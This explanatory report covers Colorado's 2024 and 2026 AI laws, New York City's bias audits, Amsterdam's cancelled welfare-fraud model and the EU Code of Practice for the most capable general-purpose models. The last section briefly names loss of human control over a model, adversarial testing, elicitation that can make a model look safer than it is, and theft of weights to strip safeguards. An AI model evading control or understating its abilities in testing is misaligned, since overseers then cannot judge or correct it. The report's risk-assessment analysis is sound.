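The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a *consequential decision*. This is a decision that significantly affects whether somebody gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance, education, health care, a legal service or an essential government service, or on what terms. Suppose a letting company in Denver with 80 employees uses a vendor's tool to score applicants for its flats. Even if an employee made every final choice, the act would have covered the tool if the score helped with the decision and could change the result.

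Both the vendor and the letting company had to use *reasonable care* to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*. The act defined such discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, age, disability, sex or another protected characteristic. Supplying or using a tool that turned away good tenants at random would not have breached this duty. If a company met the act's specific duties, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the state attorney general showed otherwise.

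The most demanding of those duties was the deployer's impact assessment. It had to cover:

- the system's purpose, benefits and setting
- any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against it
- the data that go in and the outputs that come out
- any data the deployer used to customise the system
- the measures of performance and the known limitations
- what the deployer tells people about the system
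- monitoring and safeguards after deployment

The letting company only had to include what it reasonably knew or could obtain. It didn't have to consult tenants or consider a simpler method.

A deployer had to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of an *intentional and substantial modification*, meaning a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. This test was narrower than the EU's, which is based on compliance and intended purpose. If the vendor added eviction records to the score, and some ethnic groups had more evictions than others, the company would probably have needed a new assessment. But the 90 days ran from the release of the change, so the company could have scored applicants with the new version for nearly three months before finishing the assessment. Changes that a system learned by itself didn't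 count if the deployer had determined them in advance in its first assessment and the technical documentation included them.

The company had to keep every assessment for at least three years after it last used the system. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the public had no right to see one. Applicants would have had only a summary of how the company managed the risks, posted on its website.

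Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the assessment, the yearly review and the risk management programme if they didn't train the system on their own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and passed on any suitable assessment the developer had given them. They still owed reasonable care. The exemption made sense for a landlord with five employees who bought a standard product, since the vendor knew far more about it. But the product's performance on that landlord's applicants might then go unchecked.

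A deployer's risk management programme had to be reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent recognised framework. Following one of these could also support a defence, but only for a company that had found its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and had then corrected it. The defence might have worked if the letting company found in its yearly review that the tool marked down disabled applicants, and then fixed it, but probably not if a journalist found the problem first. This rewarded companies for looking for violations, although a company would have struggled to prove that it complied with something as flexible as the NIST framework.

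### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

The bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he was "concerned about the impact this law may have on an industry" behind important advances in the state. Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce the act, called it "really problematic", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

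Supporters of the act argued that people had no other way to find out how companies judged them. A consumer-side statement on the New Mexico Legislature's website described Coloradans as "totally in the dark" about the software that helps decide who gets a flat, insurance or a job. Its writer supported the act but thought it needed strengthening.

The duties were set to start on 1 February 2026. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and several members of Congress asked for a delay until January 2027, but the legislature moved the date only to 30 June 2026. Polis then set up a working group, which proposed substantial changes in March 2026, as StateScoop reported.

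Before the legislature acted, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in federal court on 9 April. It argued that the rules on discrimination would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to match the state's preferred viewpoints. It also made claims under the constitutional rules on interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 presidential order.

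Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The court has therefore not decided whether the act was constitutional.

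Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its high-risk rules. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the US privacy organisation EPIC, stresses instead that the legislature repealed significant parts of the act and delayed it again.

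### What is law today

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the 2024 act "will not take effect". That is true in practice, but the new law repeals the 2024 act only from 1 January 2027 and doesn't change its start date of 30 June 2026. On a literal reading, deployers have had to carry out yearly assessments since that start date. Nobody is likely to enforce this duty, because of the court order and because Weiser said he wouldn't enforce the 2024 act while the new law was pending, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* reports.

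The new law covers *automated decision-making technology* that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It keeps most of the old law's subject areas but drops legal services.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None of its own; other discrimination law still applies |
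| Impact assessment | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | None |
| Risk management programme | Required, except for small deployers | None |
| After a change to the system | Deployer makes a new assessment | Developer notifies deployers within a reasonable time |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
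| Records | Three years after last use | Three years after each decision |
| Small deployers | Exempt from the assessment, on conditions | No exemption |
| Chance to fix a violation | Defence for companies that found it themselves | Usually 60 days after a notice, until 2030 |

The new law drops the duty to assess risk for both developers and deployers. The closest remaining duty is for developers to tell deployers about a system's known risks and limitations and how to monitor it. The 2024 act also covered "reasonably foreseeable" risks, so a developer couldn't avoid the duty by not looking for them. Under the new law, a developer that never compares results for different groups may have very little to disclose. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would also require developers to disclose their testing, so a letting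 company could at least see whether the system had been tested.

In place of the assessment, people have rights after a decision goes against them. Some of these rights are better defined than before. A human reviewer must be trained, consider the available primary evidence, have the authority to overturn the decision and not simply default to the tool's output. An applicant refused a flat because their file wrongly lists an eviction could use these rights to get it.

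Individual rights work much less well against discrimination. If the tool accepted 60% of applicants without a disability and 40% of equally good applicants with one, each rejected person would see only their own refusal. Their data could be correct, and the law doesn't let them correct a score. Someone would have to compare the two groups to find the disparity, and the new law doesn't require anyone to do so.

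The best argument for the new law is that discrimination law already gives companies a reason to make the comparison. The 2026 act confirms that courts can hold both developers and deployers liable, divides fault between them, and generally cancels contract terms that would shift one side's liability to the other. But a victim must first suspect discrimination and then prove it. The yearly assessment would have produced evidence before anyone sued, though only the attorney general could have demanded it.

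Enforcement will probably be modest at first. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, based on 0.4 of a full-time post. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, though people can still sue under other laws. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many companies it gave time to fix a violation.

### The dispute over human reviewers

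Companies and consumer groups are arguing about the detailed rules, which the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. In October EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. Companies want more time and narrower duties. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state has published no estimate of the costs and that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise doesn't bind later decisions.

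Crenshaw's most interesting objection is to how the October draft treats human reviewers. The state would presume that a tool had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output and the decision agreed with it. A company could rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer had independently studied substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may have reached the same correct answer on their own.

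He is right that agreement is weak evidence. If a reviewer and a tool each make the right choice in 90% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent, they will agree 82% of the time without influencing each other. But the company knows what its reviewer read and how long it took, and a rejected applicant doesn't, so it is reasonable to ask the company to produce those records. Without a rule like this, a company could avoid the law by having an employee approve every score. New York City's experience suggests this is a serious risk.

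### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent auditor to do one part of the assessment, the comparison between groups. An employer may not use an *automated employment decision tool* to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless the auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation.

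The audit's main measure is the *impact ratio*:

**impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often**

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The invented example below has 800 applicants and, for simplicity, only two racial groups.

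| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.90 |
| White | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.80 |
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The results by sex and by race both pass this test. Only the figures that combine sex and race show that the tool selects Black women far less often than any other group, so the city is right to require them.

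Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish the 0.60 ratio and keep using the tool, although it might face a lawsuit under discrimination law. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, so a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1. The audit leaves out age and disability. It also wouldn't have to test for the disadvantage to people with career gaps in the HUDERIA example, which amounts to a ratio of 0.55.

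New York City requires an audit every year, regardless of when the tool changes. If a vendor replaces its model a week after an audit, the employer can wait almost a year for the next audit. Colorado's 2024 act would have required a new assessment if the change created a foreseeable risk of discrimination.

### How many employers comply?

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

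These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight may need no audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and doesn't have to publish that decision. When the students found no audit, the employer might have had no automated tool, a tool the rules don't cover, or a covered tool that it had never audited. Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance".

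The possible compliance rates vary widely with how many of the 391 employers had a covered tool. The rates in the table are calculated as if all 18 employers that published an audit needed one.

| Employers with a covered tool | Share of them that published an audit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 200 | 9% |
| 391 | 4.6% |

A larger survey of websites would give a more precise figure for how many employers publish audits, but it wouldn't show how many should have published one.

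Because employers can decide whether the law applies to them, the published audits probably show better results than audits of all the tools in use would. Nearly all the audits in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8. Those tools may be fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has good reason not to publish it, since doing so could provoke a discrimination claim worth far more than a $500 fine. The employer can instead stop using the tool, or give its score slightly less weight and decide that the law no longer applies.

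New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints for enforcement, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The department received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right department. Even if the helpline had worked perfectly, few complaints would be weak evidence of compliance, because candidates who get no notice rarely know that a tool has screened them.

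The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. This is better evidence of a problem than the survey, because both reviews covered the same companies and the auditors found far more. It still doesn't give a violation rate. The auditors counted instances rather than companies, and called them "potential" partly because outsiders can't easily tell how much weight a company's recruiters give a score.

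The city could fix much of this without widening the law. It could require employers that use software to rank or filter candidates to publish their reasons if they skip an audit, much as US federal agencies must when they exempt a listed use. A regulator could then check those reasons. Colorado's draft presumption would go further by requiring a company whose decisions matched its tool's output to show that the tool hadn't influenced them.

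## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: an assessment that ended in cancellation

Smart Check was a machine-learning model that the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and cancelled it that November. It gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on the city's own data. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their findings in June 2025. The fullest accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the methods, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article.

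### Why the city wanted a model, and why it was cautious

Caseworkers review every welfare application in Amsterdam and can send suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. People who need the money may have to wait longer for it while they are investigated.

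Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigated, and avoid bias. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, because anyone who receives too much must repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

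Officials also knew that such systems could cause serious harm. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between fraud detection and privacy. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

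### The model and its safeguards

The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that lets staff see how each input raises or lowers a score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and, after consultation, age. They also avoided postcodes, a possible proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

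The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. If caseworkers had been harsher on one group, the model could learn the same bias. The cases were also unusual, because more than half had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that its staff had to use subjective judgement to decide what was "worth investigating".

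The city completed a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and several other reviews, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate if necessary, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff had training and instructions to discourage them from trusting the model too much. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

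### What counted as fair

The city judged fairness by the *false positive share*:

**false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group**

Lighthouse Reports published several error rates for the first version of the model. Applied to 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, they give these numbers:

| Result | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
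| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

The same model can look biased against either group, depending on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
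| Share of the group with a wrong flag (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of people not worth investigating who get a flag (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

The city chose the false positive share because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice is reasonable, but equal false positive shares can hide a difference in how the model treats innocent people. If the city had reduced wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch applicants, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of a wrong flag, against 26% for an innocent Dutch one. This is because only 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants weren't worth investigating, compared with 530 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants.

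When the groups' true rates differ, an imperfect model can't equalise all the measures of bias, so somebody has to decide which matters most. Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in arguing that reducing bias on one measure will then always increase it on another, since a more accurate model can improve on several at once. All the measures except the first depend on investigators judging correctly who was worth investigating.

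### The first tests and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, from May 2022, were poor. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

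The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch applicants more often.

To correct the model, the developers *reweighted* the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In a hypothetical dataset, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants had been worth investigating, compared with 45 of 100 Western applicants. Counting each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 as about 1.19 lowers the non-Western rate to 52.5%. Giving more weight to the 45 Western cases worth investigating, and less to the other 55, raises the Western rate to the same level. The model is then less likely to treat inputs associated with nationality as signs of error.

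After reweighting, the gap in the false positive share between nationalities almost disappeared. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers corrected only for nationality. Bias against men remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city didn't know about the effect on parents, because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children.

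### The people it would screen had already objected

Amsterdam's Participation Council had rejected the whole project before the model passed its bias test. The council, which advised the city on welfare, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented the project to it in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it.

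One of its arguments was that processing everyone's data was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A low fraud rate does make screening difficult. If a model caught 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, then among 1,000 applications it would flag 24 fraudulent ones and about 49 others, so two thirds of its flags would be wrong. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud.

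The council also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms. The developers removed age and some other inputs, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. They didn't stop the project, and the council withdrew from it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members were so afraid of another scandal.

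### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, nearly 1,600 real applications went through the reweighted model. This time a flag could lead to an actual investigation. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but mostly increased them, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. It was also biased again, but in a different direction:

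| Stage | Sex | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More wrong flags for women | More wrong flags for Dutch applicants |
| First model | Men 14% more likely to get one | Non-Dutch about 30% more likely |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Gap remained | Almost no gap |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women 22% more likely | Dutch more likely |

The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because the sources conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. Perhaps staff checked the applications the model had flagged, as the Algorithm Register describes, but didn't independently screen all the others. If so, the model is being compared with caseworkers' earlier performance on different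 applications.

The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account on its project page. The city found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better evidence because their methodology sets out the measures and tests behind it. But they had to trust the city to run those tests, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

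### Why the bias changed direction

Nobody has fully explained the change. Chance may partly explain it, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing groups. In an invented example, half the applicants are women, and the model wrongly flags 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, or about 22% more women than men. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large would appear in about 15% of such pilots. The example shows how the journalists could find a gap while the city called its analysis inconclusive.

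Reweighting may also have worked only for the older applications. The model had no data on nationality, so the new weights could only change how it treated other inputs. For example, they might have made having several recorded addresses count for less and having received benefits before count for more. If Dutch applicants in 2023 were more likely to have received benefits before, the correction would have wrongly flagged more of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city hadn't tried to correct that gap.

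A third problem was that the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applications, because the developers had trained the model on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the flagging fairer.

In the pilot, the groups that the model wrongly flagged more often were the same ones that caseworkers wrongly flagged more often. This could be a coincidence, but part of the pattern could also have come from the applicants' circumstances or from how investigators judged the flagged cases. If so, changing the model alone would not have removed that part.

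### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending it in early November 2023. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The councillors agreed the following April to end development as well. (Lighthouse Reports dates the final shelving to autumn 2024 in *The Limits of Ethical AI*.)

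The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the city's projected savings had been correct, the model would have paid for itself in less than three months, so the alderman had a financial reason to let the team continue.

He stopped Smart Check because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. No pilot could have provided that certainty. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, considers it almost impossible to prevent discrimination by algorithms completely. A more practical test would have been whether the model was clearly fairer and more accurate than the caseworkers, and it wasn't.

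### Did the process work?

On one view, the assessment worked. The city set its criteria in advance, tested the model on past cases, ran a limited pilot and stopped when the results were bad. Other authorities have done much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

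The pilot still exposed real applicants to a flawed model, and some may have been investigated needlessly. The cancellation also did not follow from the results alone, since the team read the same figures as a reason to continue, and a different alderman might have given them the extra year.

Smart Check shows that a model can pass a bias test on past applications and fail on new ones, which is a good argument for requiring tests in real use. One case can't show how often that happens, or how often a bad result leads to cancellation. Amsterdam was also unusually careful, and it made its decision soon after a national scandal. Collecting more cases helps only if they include systems that stayed in use. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), for example, studies algorithms that organisations abandoned, including SyRI, so it can't show how many flawed systems are still in use.

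### Consultation on design and on purpose

Critics conclude instead that the city should have listened when the Participation Council objected to the project's purpose in a letter 20 months before the alderman stopped the pilot. De Zwart accepts that the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, including a bias test and a human rights assessment, but calls the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He suggests that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

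The city treats the consultation as a success because the council's advice led to changes in the model. That is fair for the design, but the council had asked the city to stop, and removing age from the inputs didn't answer that request. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* say that taking part in the design phase can differ greatly from taking part in the decision, and advise staff to be clear about the scope of participation from the start. A city that will only accept advice on design should tell people so before they give up their time. HUDERIA's zero questions, about whether to build a system at all, would have been a natural place to deal with the objection, whereas Article 27 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a deployer to consult anyone.

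Better safeguards may not persuade people who object to a system's purpose. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and didn't change their basic rejection of it.

There is a good argument against giving a body like the Participation Council a veto. Its members represented the people who would bear the risk, but the city also answers to taxpayers, and elected politicians normally make such choices. But the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. The Participation Council's objection should at least have gone to the elected councillors in 2022, with a public explanation if they decided to continue. This would have cost little and might have saved the expense of the pilot.

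### Back to the caseworkers

When the city cancelled Smart Check, screening returned to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why the city holds AI to a higher standard than its staff. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replies that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too. Her answer is consistent, but it means stopping the model solved only part of the problem.

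The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times. The City of Amsterdam's 2024 letter to councillors, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a planned pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. Because random checks don't single anyone out, they would show how often each group makes mistakes. The city would need that information to judge either a caseworker or a model fairly, and the 3,400 past investigations couldn't provide it.

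## The most capable general-purpose models: EU, US state and Korean rules

Amsterdam could test Smart Check on old welfare applications because the model had one use. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single use to test, since the same model may summarise a nurse's notes, write software for a bank and help a criminal hack into a bank. Its developer doesn't know who will use it or whom it will affect, so the developer can't answer the questions about context that begin a HUDERIA assessment.

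The EU, South Korea and three US states deal with this by requiring developers to assess the model itself. They pick out the most capable models, mainly by how much computation went into training, and require their developers to look for very large harms, such as a major cyberattack. They mostly leave smaller harms to the rules for particular uses. For example, if a recruiter uses a chatbot to rank CVs, the rules for the most capable models would rarely lead anyone to check how it treats people with career gaps.

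### Compute as a first screen

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is only a rough guide to capability, but a developer can calculate it before the model exists and its capabilities can be tested. Under the EU AI Act, a model poses *systemic risk* if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

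A fixed number goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2026, and better methods cut that to a third every year:

| Year | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

A new company could then build an equally dangerous model below the American or Korean threshold after one year, or below the EU's after three. The Commission can designate smaller models, which is a sensible remedy if it notices them in time. California's remedy is slower. Its Department of Technology must start reviewing the law's definitions by January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, but only the legislature can change them.

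### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

An unofficial online copy, EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55*, gives 2 August 2025 as the start date. The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it do harm
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from developing the model
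3. document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

These duties are even more general than those in Article 9, which start from an intended purpose. The practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. The Code is voluntary, but under *Article 55* a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

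A developer that follows the Code first writes a *framework*, its standing plan for managing systemic risk. It then identifies each model's risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; attacks on computer systems; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights.

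For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, which partly replace the context that a general-purpose model lacks. Knowing that a model is good at programming is not enough to judge how much harm to expect. A scenario might describe a criminal with little training using the model to shut down a hospital's network. The developer can then ask how much the model adds to what the criminal could already do, and who would stop the attack.

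The evidence comes partly from outside the model, such as records of past attacks, and partly from evaluations. These may include question sets, simulated attacks, and experiments that compare what people achieve with and without the model. Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called *elicitation*. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, because a model that fails at a task with a simple prompt may succeed with better tools and a hundred attempts.

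### Acceptance criteria and safety margins

Under the Code, each developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk. It divides each risk into measurable tiers, mostly by capability, and decides which tiers it will accept and with what safeguards. It must include a safety margin to allow for weak tests, safeguards that fail and abilities that emerge later.

Suppose a developer decides that its model needs extra safeguards if it can complete a simulated attack in half of all attempts, and allows a margin of 20 percentage points:

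**action level = 50% − 20 points = 30%**

In the developer's own tests, the model succeeds in 10 of 40 attempts (25%). That is below the action level, although with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as 41%. Outside evaluators with better tools then get 16 successes in 40 attempts (40%). The developer has to add safeguards before release because of the margin, without which neither result would require action.

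The margin helps only if it is large enough, and the developer chooses its size. A rival with a margin of 5 points could get the same results and release its model unchanged. Article 9 has the same weakness, since it also lets providers choose their thresholds, but a mistake with these models could affect far more people.

The Code's examples of safeguards, according to the law firm BCLP, include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and giving people access in stages. The developer must also protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run a copy and try to remove the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

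### The model report and outside evaluators

A developer must give the AI Office a *Safety and Security Model Report* by the time it puts a model on the market. The report covers the risks, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it promptly sends an interim report.

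A developer can submit the report and release the model on the same day, without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report. This is faster than the American system for medical devices, where the FDA reviews a product before sale. But the Office can usually correct a bad decision only after release, and it may not find a mistake until millions of people have started using the model.

As an earlier check, the developer must have independent evaluators test the model. It can skip this if the model is *similarly safe or safer* than one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

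To qualify for this lighter treatment, the new model must raise no materially different scenarios, score at most negligibly higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, and have no known change that could foreseeably increase the risk. A smaller and cheaper version of an existing model might qualify. The exemption is reasonable, since repeating every test on a weaker model would take evaluators away from stronger ones. Its weakness is that it relies on benchmarks, which can miss an ability that nobody thought to test.

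### Updates and incidents

The developer must update its report when its original reasons for releasing a model are in doubt, for instance because users have found a new way to get dangerous help from it. If the doubt comes from a change the developer is planning, it must finish the new assessment before making the changed model available. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. It also runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training, and reviews its framework at least once a year.

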